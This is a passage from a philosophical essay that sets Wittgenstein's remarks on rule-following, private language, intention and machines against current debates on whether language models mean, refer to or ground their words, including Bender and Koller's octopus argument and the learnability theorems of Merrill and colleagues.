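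The American philosopher Saul Kripke built a book on this paradox in 1982. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out his best-known example. Suppose that you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, quus:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57; otherwise 5.

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
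|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

You could have correctly worked out all 3,249 sums of two numbers from 0 to 56 (57 × 57), and your answers would fit both plus and quus. The sceptic grants that your memory is perfect and that you never miscalculate. He wants to know what fact about you made it true that you meant plus. It can't be a formula you had in mind, because someone could read the formula as a description of quus. He argues that it can't be your disposition to answer "125" either. Your dispositions are finite, while there are infinitely many sums, and they include dispositions to make mistakes. What you meant is also supposed to settle what you should say, and your dispositions only concern what you will say.

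Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that there is no such fact. In place of one, he describes when people are entitled to say that somebody means plus, namely when the person's answers agree with theirs often enough. (Kripke didn't endorse this himself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out, he was presenting Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke".)

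McDowell (1984), in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, objects that Kripke has no room for the second half of §201, where Wittgenstein says that the paradox rests on the mistaken idea that whenever we follow a rule we first interpret it. If we did, every interpretation would need another to fix how to take it, unless there were one that couldn't be interpreted, which McDowell thinks is a myth. Wittgenstein concludes that we can grasp a rule in a way "which is *not* an *interpretation*", and that this shows in what people call obeying the rule and going against it. We have learned to react to a signpost in a certain way, but that only explains how we came to do so. We go by the signpost only because there is a regular use of signposts, a custom (§198).

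McDowell's reading of §201 is clearly better than Kripke's, since Wittgenstein does call the paradox a misunderstanding. But it doesn't settle Kripke's question. Someone who wants to know what makes 125 the right answer may not learn much from hearing that there is a custom of adding. Wittgenstein would reply that justifications run out somewhere: "This is simply what I do" (§217).

Philosophers also dispute whether a custom needs more than one person. Wittgenstein writes that thinking one is obeying a rule is not obeying it, so nobody can obey a rule "privately" (§202). Peacocke and McDowell take him to require a community. Baker and Hacker, as reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think he requires only regularity over many occasions, which a lifelong Robinson Crusoe could meet. Blackburn adds that a community doesn't obviously help, because whatever seems right to all its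 members will then be right. Wittgenstein also imagines people who talk only to themselves and an explorer who translates their language (§243), which counts against the strictest community reading.

Wittgenstein notes that we sometimes speak as if all of a machine's future movements were already in it, like objects in a drawer (§193). He points out that this is true of a machine in a drawing, which we use to stand for a certain way of moving, but the parts of a real machine can bend, break off or melt. So if an adding machine with a worn gear prints 5 for 68 + 57, we say that it is broken rather than that it has been computing quus correctly. We say this because we built it and use it for adding. A later section discusses whether a language model follows rules in any sense of its own.

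### The diary

Wittgenstein asks at §243 whether there could be a language whose words refer to the speaker's immediate private sensations, so that nobody else could understand it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains, it must be impossible for others to understand even in principle. A diary in code would not count, since somebody might crack the code.

Wittgenstein's argument begins with how we learn words for sensations. A child falls over and cries, and adults teach the child exclamations, and later sentences, to use in place of crying (§244). The word "pain" doesn't mean crying, but other people can see how it is connected with crying. A private language would have no such connections, leaving only a person with a sensation and a sign.

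Suppose then that I want to keep a diary of a certain sensation (§258). I write "S" on every day that I have it. I can't define "S" in words, because words belong to a language I share. So I concentrate on the sensation as I write the sign, and try to impress the connection on myself. This is supposed to make me remember the connection correctly in future, but nothing has settled what would count as correct. If I write "S" next Tuesday, there is no difference between the sensation being the same and its seeming the same to me. Wittgenstein concludes that "here we can't talk about 'right'."

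The argument relies on the diarist having nothing to check a memory of "S" against, whereas I can check my memory of a train's departure time against the timetable. Wittgenstein says that appealing from one memory of "S" to another is like buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true (§265). Many early critics overlooked this difference. They thought the argument relied on the unreliability of memory, and replied that the same doubt would then undermine public language. When Wittgenstein later supposes that the entries go with a rise in blood pressure, "S" acquires a use, and it no longer matters whether I have recognised some inner object correctly (§270).

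The best-known illustration is the beetle (§293). Wittgenstein imagines that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and nobody can look into anyone else's. If the word has a use among these people, the thing in the box plays no part in it. The thing might keep changing, or the box might even be empty. When an imagined critic objects that this makes the sensation of pain a nothing, Wittgenstein answers that it is "not a *something*, but not a *nothing* either" (§304). He rejects the idea that "pain" works as the name of an object in a box, but he doesn't deny that people are in pain.

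Interpreters disagree about almost every part of this, including whether it is an argument at all. If it works, we can't say that people mean something by "pain" simply because each has attached the word to a private item, and that a machine doesn't because it has no such item. It still wouldn't follow that a machine does mean something by the word. At §315 Wittgenstein asks whether someone who had never felt pain could understand "pain", and how one would decide, and he leaves both questions open.

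### Knowing how to go on

Wittgenstein asks whether you know the alphabet day and night, or only while you are thinking of it (§148). You can be in pain continuously since yesterday, but it would be odd to say that you have *continuously* understood a word since then. He says the grammar of "knows" is "closely related" to that of "can" and "is able to", and to that of "understands" (§150). By grammar he means how we use a word and what it makes sense to say with it.

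In Wittgenstein's example, A writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and B suddenly says that he can go on (§151). B may have thought of the formula *n*² + *n* − 1, or he may have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10. Either way he will write 41 next. Or he may have had only a feeling that it was easy. None of this is the understanding itself, because the formula could occur to someone who didn't understand it (§152). B is entitled to say that he can go on because of the circumstances, such as his having learned algebra and used such formulas before (§179). We judge whether he was right to say it by what he does next (§180).

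Wittgenstein distinguishes symptoms from criteria (§354). A falling barometer is a symptom of rain, as experience has taught us. Looking and feeling wet outside is a criterion, because it is part of what we call rain, even though appearances can deceive. Applying a formula correctly is a criterion of understanding it (§146). But no particular number of correct steps is enough to prove that the pupil has mastered the series (§145), and if B gets stuck, we may say that he was wrong or that he could have gone on a moment ago and now can't (§181).

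One might reply that B's knowledge is the brain state on which his ability must depend. Wittgenstein says at §149 that there ought then to be two criteria for that state: what the person does, and how the apparatus is constructed, quite apart from what it does. Without the second criterion, "He is in the state of knowing the alphabet" only repeats that he can recite it. The demand is reasonable, and an experimenter who can examine a system's internal workings might meet it.

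Wittgenstein's examples of knowing are mostly the alphabet, number series and chess. Knowing that Ann is in the hall is less obviously an ability, though someone who knows it can do various things, such as tell a guest where to find her. Saying that all knowledge is ability would go beyond the text. Wittgenstein also restricts the use of "know", so that I can't say I know I am in pain, except perhaps as a joke, because it makes no sense for me to doubt it (§246). He is less strict than one might expect about people who can't explain what they do. He asks whether calculating prodigies who get the right answer but can't say how are really calculating, and replies only, "A family of cases" (§236).

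### A machine that reads

The passage on reading at §156 to §158 comes closest to current arguments about what goes on inside a language model. Wittgenstein uses "reading" to mean turning print into speech, whether or not the reader understands the text. An experienced reader does this fluently, while a beginner spells out some words and guesses others. When both say the same word, we want to say that something different must be happening in each of them, if not in their consciousness, then in their brains. Wittgenstein says that such mechanisms are "only hypotheses, models designed to explain" what we observe.

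He then imagines people, or creatures of some other kind, whom a trainer uses as reading machines. A new pupil makes sounds when he sees written words, and one of them is roughly right. A bystander says that he is reading, but the trainer calls it an accident. The pupil gets more and more words right, until the trainer says, "Now he can read!" Wittgenstein says that it makes no sense here to ask which word the pupil read first, unless we define it, for example as the first word in the first series of 50 words he reads correctly. He says that the pupil's behaviour changed when he began to read.

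It would be different with a device that turned marks into sounds as a pianola plays music from a roll. We could say that it read its first word only after someone had connected certain parts with wires. For Wittgenstein, then, whether the mechanism matters depends on what we are using "read" to say. A language model is an awkward case for him because it acquires its abilities through training, as the pupil does, but people can inspect its parts, as they can a pianola's.

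He also considers the objection that a better knowledge of the brain would let us see the moment at which "the reading connexion has been set up" (§158). He asks whether we have found out that there is such a connection or have assumed that there must be one. He goes further in *Zettel*, a collection of remarks cut from his typescripts, where he says that no supposition seems more natural to him than that no process in the brain corresponds to thinking, so that nobody could read off a person's thoughts from it (§608). He compares plants whose seeds always produce the same kind of plant, although nothing in the seed corresponds to the plant. He wants to keep this possibility open but offers no evidence for it. The possibility counts against the claim that a system that answers correctly *must* contain something with the structure of the answer. It isn't a reason not to look for such a structure,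 and if somebody finds one, the possibility doesn't hold in that case.

### What resembles a human being

At §281 Wittgenstein writes that we can say only of a living human being, or of something that behaves like one, that it has sensations, sees, is blind, or is conscious or unconscious. This leaves open which things are similar enough, and in what respects, although people sometimes quote the passage as a verdict against machines.

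He discusses machines directly at §359 and §360. Could a machine think, or be in pain? He replies by asking whether we should call the human body such a machine, since "it surely comes as close as possible to being such a machine". An imagined speaker then insists that a machine surely can't think, and Wittgenstein asks whether that is an empirical statement. He says that it isn't, and that we speak of thinking only in the case of a human being "and what is like one". He adds that people also talk this way about dolls and, no doubt, spirits. (He had already raised the question in the *Blue Book*, notes that he dictated to his students in the 1930s.)

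If "A machine can't think" isn't empirical, then no experiment has established it. On Wittgenstein's view, it expresses how we use the word "think". That use depends on likeness to a human being, and a machine could become more like one than any machine was in his lifetime. Other remarks show what sort of likeness he has in mind. It is hard to see how a stone could have sensations, but if we look at a wriggling fly, "pain seems able to get a foothold here" (§284). A parrot and a gramophone both produce words, but we don't say that they talk to themselves, because we say this only of what can speak in the ordinary sense (§344). A chatbot can do much more of what a person does with words than a gramophone can, but in other ways it is less like a person than a fly is. Wittgenstein doesn't say in these remarks how to weigh the likenesses against each other, and the answer need not be the same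 for "thinks" as for "is in pain".

Some concepts also apply to a creature only if much else is true of its life. A dog can believe that its master is at the door, but Wittgenstein asks whether it can believe that he will come the day after tomorrow. He raises this question in Part II of the *Investigations*, where he suggests that only those who have mastered a language can hope. He also doubts that one could teach a dog to simulate pain. It might learn to howl when nothing hurt, but the surroundings needed for this to count as pretending would still be missing (§250).

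### Intending

Wittgenstein writes that an intention "is embedded in its situation, in human customs and institutions" (§337). If chess didn't exist, for example, I couldn't intend to play it, whatever went through my mind. But the rules don't all pass through my mind when I say, "Let's play a game of chess." The connection between my words and the rules lies in the list of rules, in the teaching of the game and in "the day-to-day practice of playing" (§197).

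This can't be the whole story, because a few hundred remarks later he asks for the natural expression of an intention and tells us to look at a cat stalking a bird (§647), and cats have no institutions. The obvious way to reconcile the two passages is to say that whether an intention requires a practice depends on what is intended. A cat can intend to catch a bird without one, but nothing could intend to castle in chess or sign a contract without the practice that makes those acts possible.

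Wittgenstein also distinguishes saying what one is going to do from forecasting it. Someone announces that he is about to take two powders and that he will be sick half an hour later (§631). His claim that he will be sick is a forecast based on experience, but his claim that he will take the powders isn't, because he hasn't observed his own behaviour and worked out what he is likely to do. Other people can still often predict a man's actions from such an announcement (§632). If he failed to take the powders, we would want to know whether he had changed his mind, been interrupted or been insincere.

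No single inner event makes something an intention. If I remember that "for a moment" I was going to deceive somebody, and I try to recall exactly what happened, I find some thoughts, feelings and movements, and connections with earlier situations (§645). Even if a particular tickle accompanied every one of my intentions, I would have no right to call the tickle the intention (§646). Saying the words to myself isn't enough either. I might have said "Now I'll deceive him" without being quite serious, so "the most explicit expression of intention is by itself insufficient evidence of intention" (§641). If I am ashamed of the intention, "the whole history of the incident" justifies my shame (§644).

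This makes it harder to ascribe an intention to a machine on the basis of a sentence it has produced, however explicit, and equally hard to deny it one on the ground that nobody has found where in the machine the intending happens, since nobody has found that in a person either. Wittgenstein asks why I tell people what I was going to do as well as what I did, and answers that I want to tell them something about myself that goes beyond what happened at the time (§659). Whether a model's statements about its plans convey anything similar about the model depends on how they fit with what it does before and afterwards.

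### The use test

These remarks suggest the use test, on which a system means, knows or intends something if what it does plays the right part in a practice that has standards of correctness. The right part varies with the word. The builder's assistant understands "slab" if he brings slabs when the builder calls for them and treats bringing a pillar as a mistake. The pupil knows how to continue the series if he can go on correctly and not just by accident. To tell whether someone intends something, we look at what came before and what follows, and no one can intend to play chess unless the game exists.

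Unlike the verbal test, the use test doesn't require a system to report what it knows. The assistant couldn't say that slabs are flat, because his language has no words for it. The use test also doesn't require any particular arrangement inside the system, as the structural test does. But it is less definite than either, because someone has to decide which practice is relevant and what counts as taking part.

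Wittgenstein would probably have disliked being credited with a test. He writes, "We may not advance any kind of theory" (§109), and says that philosophy may only describe the actual use of language and "leaves everything as it is" (§124). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that he doesn't offer use as material for a theory. He tells philosophers to look at how words work in particular cases.

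Scholars disagree about whether he kept to this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on private language calls readings "substantial" if they find positive views in the *Investigations*, such as an account of the conditions under which words make sense. On "resolute" readings, like Conant and Diamond's of the *Tractatus*, he relies only on any competent speaker's ability to tell sense from nonsense. Stephen Mulhall thinks the text supports both kinds of reading but prefers the resolute one. Robert Fogelin and David Stern think Wittgenstein was divided. In the book, Wittgenstein claims to have found a way to stop doing philosophy whenever he wants to, but his friend Rush Rhees reported him as saying, "But that's a lie; I can't."

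The dispute affects how much the use test can settle. Wittgenstein says that if anyone tried to advance theses in philosophy, nobody could debate them, "because everyone would agree to them" (§128). People agree that the builder's assistant understands "slab", but they disagree about whether a chatbot knows what it tells them, so anyone who uses the test to settle that question is advancing a thesis and will have to argue for it.

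## Can words be meant by a system that learned them from text? Arguments about reference and grounding

The first large language models learned from text alone, which is like learning the builder's language from a list of his calls. Philosophers use "grounding" for whatever connects words to the things they are about. Perception, action, or a chain of earlier speakers can provide this connection, but philosophers disagree about whether text alone can.

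Part of the disagreement comes from the word "mean". Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, recall a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, between linguistic meaning, which a sentence has whoever utters it, and speaker meaning, which is what somebody intends to get across. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, has a neighbour say "That deerhound is beautiful" about a wolfhound. The word "deerhound" applies to a different breed, but she is talking about the wolfhound. A chatbot's sentence might have a linguistic meaning even if the chatbot means nothing by it.

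### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning. By form they mean whatever is observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey. These intents are about things outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!", for example, wants a window opened. In their view, to understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it.

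They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. It has never seen the things they write about, so it couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

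Small talk goes well, because any coherent reply will do. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus can't build one, but it repeats what B often said to such messages, "Cool idea, great job!", and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus fails here.

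Bender and Koller use the story to claim that the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" means, and to predict that its replies will eventually reveal this. The prediction has held up poorly. When they sent the bear message to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!", but today's chatbots give sensible advice. Bender and Koller thought that an octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies, because people always have new things to say, but a network that generalises doesn't have to.

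The first claim doesn't depend on how good the replies are. Bender and Koller support it with two simpler cases. In one, a model learns from all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing what a program does when it runs, and we then ask it to run one. In the other, it learns from English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and we ask how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They agree that these tests are unfair, which they say is their point, because the training data lack what the model would need. They add that children don't learn a language by overhearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television, for instance, didn't learn German from it.

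Bender and Koller also cite Wittgenstein in support of their view. They read "meaning is use" as referring to conveying intents to real people, not to how words are distributed in a collection of texts. They are right that use is more than the distribution of words, since use in the *Investigations* includes actions, as Grindrod (2024) also points out in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. But Wittgenstein gives less support to the idea that meaning rests on intents, since he thought that an intention depends on the customs around it (§337).

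Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun argue in "AI and the Limits of Language" (2022) that the limits of language models come more from language than from the models. They describe language as a highly compressed way of passing on knowledge, which works because speakers can leave out what their listeners already know from living in the world. On their view, a model trained only on text would have a shallow understanding however much it read. One reply is that other texts often state what one text leaves out. Browning and LeCun's argument concerns how much a model knows. That is a separate question from whether its words are about anything, since someone who has no idea how to ride a bicycle can still talk about bicycles.

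### How much assertions give away

Bender and Koller acknowledge a gap in their Java example. Programmers write tests such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", which record what a piece of code should produce, so a reader could learn something about what code does without running it. They reply that the learner would first have to recognise a test as a test. Ordinary text contains similar assertions, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns." In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a perfect learner could learn from such assertions.

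Merrill and colleagues give their learner an easier task than it would face in practice. It may ask an oracle whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and the oracle always answers correctly. After finitely many questions, the learner must store a representation of each expression. It must then be able to tell from these representations, without asking anything more, whether two expressions have the same value in any given context. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation, and they allow no mistakes.

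Their first theorem shows that emulation is always possible for languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2+2" does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all strings of symbols in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks with the oracle whether each equals the expression it is working on. It represents the expression by the position of the first match. For "2+2", the oracle returns no for 0, 1, 2 and 3, and yes for 4. The search for "1+3" also stops at 4, so the two expressions get the same representation, while "2+6" gets a different one because its search stops at 8. The search always ends, since the list contains the expression itself.

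The second theorem concerns languages in which the value of an expression can change with the context. Suppose every program in a language defines a function, leq(), which checks whether a number *n* is less than a number *M*. Each program states its own *n*, but *M* is the same in all of them. The learner doesn't know *M*, which may be infinite, and has to work out when leq() has the same value as True. It asks about programs where *n* is 10, 100 and 1000, and the answer is yes each time.

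| *n* in the program | leq() if *M* is 1001 | leq() if *M* is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | True | True |
| 100 | True | True |
| 1000 | True | True |
| 5000 | False | True |

The answers are the same in both languages, so the learner stores the same representations for both and will be wrong about 5000 in one of them. Asking more questions doesn't help, because *M* could always be one more than the largest *n* the learner has asked about. If *M* had to be finite, the learner could count upwards until it got its first no, but *M* may be infinite, so the learner can't determine whether to stop.

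This problem is much like that of the pupil who wrote 1004 after 1000. A programmer who saw only the oracle's answers would face it too, so the theorem doesn't show that people can learn something from finite evidence that machines can't. The theorem also requires *n* to be unlimited. If *n* never exceeds a million, about twenty questions are enough, because each can halve the range in which *M* might lie. Merrill and colleagues prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect English to be, if anything, harder than code.

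The learner in the first theorem finds out that "2+2" goes with "4", but not that these expressions stand for numbers. Merrill and colleagues accept that a system without grounding can't identify things in the world. In the terms of the *Tractatus*, the learner gets the relations between the elements of a picture but not the "feelers" that connect those elements to reality.

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested the idea on small models trained on equations between logical formulas. A simple classifier using the internal state of a model built like GPT-2 was 98.8% accurate at predicting whether two new formulas had the same truth value. Accuracy fell to 79.9% when the researchers changed the language so that a formula's value could depend on its context.

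Text can also reveal which sentences follow from which. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, begin with an imaginary speaker who picks true sentences at random. Suppose she says, "The kitchen and hall lights are on." She is then as likely to add "The hall light is on" as to repeat herself, because the second sentence is true whenever the first is. "The cellar light is on" is less likely, unless she always believes it when she believes the first. If *p*(*xy*) is the probability that she says *x* and then *y*, *x* entails *y* exactly when

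*p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*)

A more complicated equation does the same for speakers who try to be informative and brief. But estimating these probabilities by counting takes about 10¹⁰ sentences for entailments between four-word sentences, which is roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word ones.

A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, so it might need less text. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the test to real models and detected entailment well above chance. On most of their data, however, they had to reverse the test, because sentences that followed from the text so far were more likely than the theory predicted. The theory assumes that people never say what they have already implied, but they often do, for example when they explain something. The models had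 therefore learned something about entailment, although the theory was wrong about how it affects the probability of a sentence.

### Borrowed names

A system could know how all its sentences are related and still not know who Peano was. According to Saul Kripke's causal theory of reference, this needn't stop it from referring to him. Someone names a baby, other people pick up the name, and later uses refer to that person because a chain connects them to the naming. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies this theory to language models.

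Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, retell Mandelkern and Linzen's main example before criticising it. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she knows nothing else about him. When she repeats this to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. So she can refer to Peano even though her only belief about him is wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that a model's training texts are likewise "forms with particular histories of meaningful use", rather than the bare marks described in the octopus argument.

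Kripke, though, required that whoever picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to my pet aardvark, I am no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think the required intention would have to be very slight, perhaps only a general intention to be part of a linguistic community. They see no clear argument either way about whether models can have it.

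Steffen Koch, in a paper called "Babbling stochastic parrots?", replies that a model doesn't need the intention because its design serves the same purpose. In a passage Green quotes, Koch says that models are built to apply words "in just the same way as these words are used" in their training texts. Green disagrees, because nobody has shown that people learn words as models do, from statistics over an enormous body of text, and because people also use words to describe a red beach ball in front of them or to apologise. Green is right about the wording, but Koch's argument requires only that names still refer to the same things. Two people can refer to the same person by name even if they learned the name in different ways and do different things with it.

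Green thinks there is a simpler route to the same conclusion. J. L. Austin used the term "phatic act" for uttering words as words of a particular language, in accordance with its grammar. Someone may know that "Mbwa anabweka" is a Swahili sentence made up of a noun and a verb without knowing what it means. If they utter it, they still produce a sentence that means that the dog barks, and it can be true. Dust that settled on the floor in the shape of the same letters would not form words. Models are sensitive to grammar, so on Green's view they perform phatic acts, and their words have their usual linguistic meaning. Unlike a theory about naming, this argument also covers words like "if" and "all".

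Green deliberately sets a low standard. A computer that assembles station announcements from a stock of phrases probably meets it. Its announcement "The train to Leeds is late" does mean that the train to Leeds is late, but the computer needn't know anything about trains.

Grindrod aims for something closer to what an ordinary speaker does. He borrows Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. Producers can interact with the thing named and recognise it, so they can add to what the community knows about it. Consumers rely on what producers have passed on. Everyone now alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we use it in the full sense. Grindrod argues that a language model is a consumer of all its words. He leaves out Evans's further requirement that speakers show an intention to take part in a particular naming practice, so he can't simply cite Evans's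 authority. His suggestion is still the most useful in the debate, because it explains both how the octopus could talk about coconuts and why it couldn't help anyone find one.

### Are the outputs meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's output has even linguistic meaning. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

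In support of the first, they describe a woman called Sita who sees what everyone else can tell is a cricket bat stuck in a window. She mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." They expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false, so what "bat" means here depends on her and not on how her listeners would naturally take it. More generally, they argue that sounds and marks have no meaning of their own, and that infinitely many possible languages could give them one, so something about the speaker has to settle which language she is speaking. The intention needn't be conscious. It is enough that Sita has separate concepts of the animal and the equipment, and that her concept of the animal explains why she spoke.

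The case of Sita shows that an intention can decide between two meanings a word already has, but not that a word has no meaning without an intention. Grindrod, following Emma Borg, notes that people may have needed intentions to set up a convention without needing them every time someone follows it. If nothing settles whether a model's "Aristotle" refers to the philosopher or the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, Green would call the sentence ambiguous, as human sentences sometimes are.

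To support the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that tokens often don't match units of meaning, that the same kind of network can process amino acids, and that training rewards only the prediction of tokens. They also say that a model encodes "bat" in the same list of numbers whether the word refers to a mammal or to sporting equipment, but this is true only of the numbers that go into the first layer, before attention mixes in the surrounding text. On their account, an implicit intention is a connection between an inner representation and behaviour. Their argument therefore can't settle whether a model has a state that stands for the animal and explains its choice of words. Answering that question requires experiments on the model's activations.

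If a model's outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why they seem to make sense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare them to an ant's trail that happens to trace an English sentence in the sand. We can read the trail only by pretending that somebody wrote it, and they call what we find this way "ersatz meaning". They accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has real meaning, because copying preserves what Carson meant. To show that a model doesn't preserve meaning, they imagine a community whose texts look exactly like ours but mean something wildly different. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same parameters as one trained on ours.

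It would, as the causal theory predicts. If the website had been about another man called Peano, Lucy might have had exactly the same thoughts in her head, but she would have been talking about him instead. The example counts only against people who think that a word's meaning must be found in the parameters. A model's output, unlike an ant's trail, has a history that connects it with English, so the conclusion that the outputs have no meaning at all seems too strong. Whether the model itself means anything by them is a harder question, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise may still be true.

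### Meaning as inference

Another defence of language models starts from how sentences support one another. From "This is an apple" we can infer "This is a fruit", and someone who refused to do so would hardly know what "apple" means. The philosopher Robert Brandom bases his account of meaning on such inferences, which people make without first consulting a premise like "All apples are fruit". *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* argues that models learn these inferences from text in much the same way. On this view, reference depends on which words can replace one another in our inferences. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" refer to the same thing because we can swap them.

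The paper concludes that we should see models as "systems that say nothing about the structure of the world". It argues that if we changed "Apples are red" to "Apples are rainbow-coloured" throughout the training data, the model would come to believe that apples are rainbow-coloured. But a person who had never seen an apple and trusted the same texts would believe this too. We would call the belief false, and calling it false makes sense only if the belief is about apples.

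Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better objection to the view that a word's meaning comes from the inferences it allows. On this view, "and" means what it does because we can go from "A and B" to "A", and from "A" together with "B" to "A and B". An electronic AND gate has the same structure, since its output is 1 only when both its inputs are. But the 1 may stand for a high voltage or a bright lamp, and nothing in the structure makes it stand for truth. This is a serious problem if the inferences run only from words to words. Brandom's own version of the view also counts the circumstances in which it is right to use a word, and these can include seeing an apple. Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant in a footnote that a model that takes in images could fit this version, while one that takes in only text could not. Brandom also thinks of inferences as moves that people can hold one another to, which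 raises the question of norms.

### Helen Keller and the surrounding text

Christoph Durt, Tom Froese and Thomas Fuchs take a middle position in a 2023 paper on language models and the patterns of human language use. They think that text contains part of the pattern of use, because what people write reflects how they live, and that a model can learn this part without having lived. The surrounding text can also partly replace the situation in which people speak. For example, a character in a novel says, "It's cold in here," and another gets up and closes the window. The narrator describes what someone in the room would have seen, so a reader can learn that the remark may be a request. A model can learn this too, but it has never acted in such a situation, and the three don't think it understands what it writes.

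People who believe that text could be enough sometimes cite Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in 1882, at nineteen months. When she was six, her teacher, Anne Sullivan, began spelling words into her hand. By Keller's account, she grasped that things have names when Sullivan held one of her hands under a water pump and spelled "water" into the other. She later wrote books that freely used the vocabulary of sight. In 1903 a reviewer complained that all her knowledge was hearsay.

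Keller's life shows that a person can master a language without sight or hearing, and can use colour words sensibly without having seen colours. In Evans's terms, she was a consumer of "red" but a producer of "water", which was running over her hand as she learned the word. She also had taste, smell and movement, and a teacher who responded to what she did. A model trained only on text would be a consumer of every word it has, which no human being has ever been. So Keller's case is good evidence against the view that a speaker must have perceived whatever she talks about, but it doesn't show whether a speaker could talk about things without ever having perceived anything.

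### Images, tools and actions

The leading models of 2026 have learned from more than text, and Bender and Koller don't claim their argument covers such systems. They write that a system could conceivably learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that those data represent what people intend. Models now train on pictures and words together, so they can answer how many dogs are jumping in a picture. They can also run a program and get its output, which directly answers the Java example.

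Suppose a user asks a model to delete a file called notes.txt. The model issues the command, lists the folder and finds that the file is gone. If it had deleted the wrong file, the list would show that too. This is close to the builder's game, with files in place of slabs, and it is hard to deny that "notes.txt" is connected to something here.

Grindrod's claim that models are only consumers has also become doubtful. A model that finds a new crack in photographs of a bridge adds to what people know about the bridge. It may still not be a producer in Evans's sense, because producers can recognise the thing again, and a model with fixed parameters would have to rely on saved notes to do so. Grindrod also doubted that later training could connect a model to the world, because it was a "relatively marginal procedure" compared with text prediction. That was fair in 2024, but reinforcement learning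 is now the basis of reasoning models.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) asks whether the human kind of involvement with the world is only one way for words to refer. If it is, we have no reason to expect the same answer for all of a model's words. A model can act on files, and it has processed pictures of coconuts. For the name "Peano", it depends on other people's texts, as we do, while for the word "pain", no camera or tool has given it the sensation.

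Other objections still apply. The second theorem of Merrill and colleagues holds for any finite number of answers, including those a model gets by running the programs itself. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that an image is just another list of numbers inside the model, open to as many interpretations as the text, and that adding a camera doesn't give the model an intention. A model can now look at Green's beach ball and call it red, but more pictures won't settle whether it can apologise, which depends partly on whether anyone can hold it to what it says.

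## Norms, correction and accountability: does a model follow rules?

If Ann tells Bob that the hall light is off and he finds it on, he can complain, and she has to take her words back or explain herself. Brandom bases his account of meaning on exchanges like this. When Ann asserts something, she commits herself to it and to whatever follows from it. She is entitled to that commitment if she has a good reason for it, such as having just looked. When Bob tells her that the light is on, she is still committed to its being off, but she loses her entitlement until she can answer him. People keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. On his account, to understand an assertion is to know how it changes the score.

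Critics who start from the use of words often say that a language model does not follow rules. They argue that people can hold themselves to a correction, answer for what they say, and share a life in which words have a point, while a program that predicts tokens does none of these things. But developers now train and use models in ways the early critics never saw, so each of these claims needs to be checked separately.

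### Correction

People rarely consult the rules of their language while they talk. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars pointed out that they couldn't always do so, because they would first have to understand the language the rules were stated in, which has rules of its own. Talking also differs from a bee's dance, which has a pattern that no other bee taught or criticised. Sellars placed a child's early speech between consulting rules and having an untaught pattern like the bee's. Adults who know the rules encourage responses that fit them and discourage the rest, so the child's speech comes to fit the rules because of the rules, although the child couldn't state them. Later the child can use the same rules to criticise other people and itself.

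Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, apply this to chatbots. They grant that training produces Sellars's middle kind of behaviour, with a learning algorithm in the role of the adults, but they are less sure that this amounts to following rules. A system might follow a rule explicitly, by knowing and applying it, or implicitly, without knowing that it does. Or it might only behave as if it followed one, as the Earth "follows" the law of gravity when it orbits the Sun.

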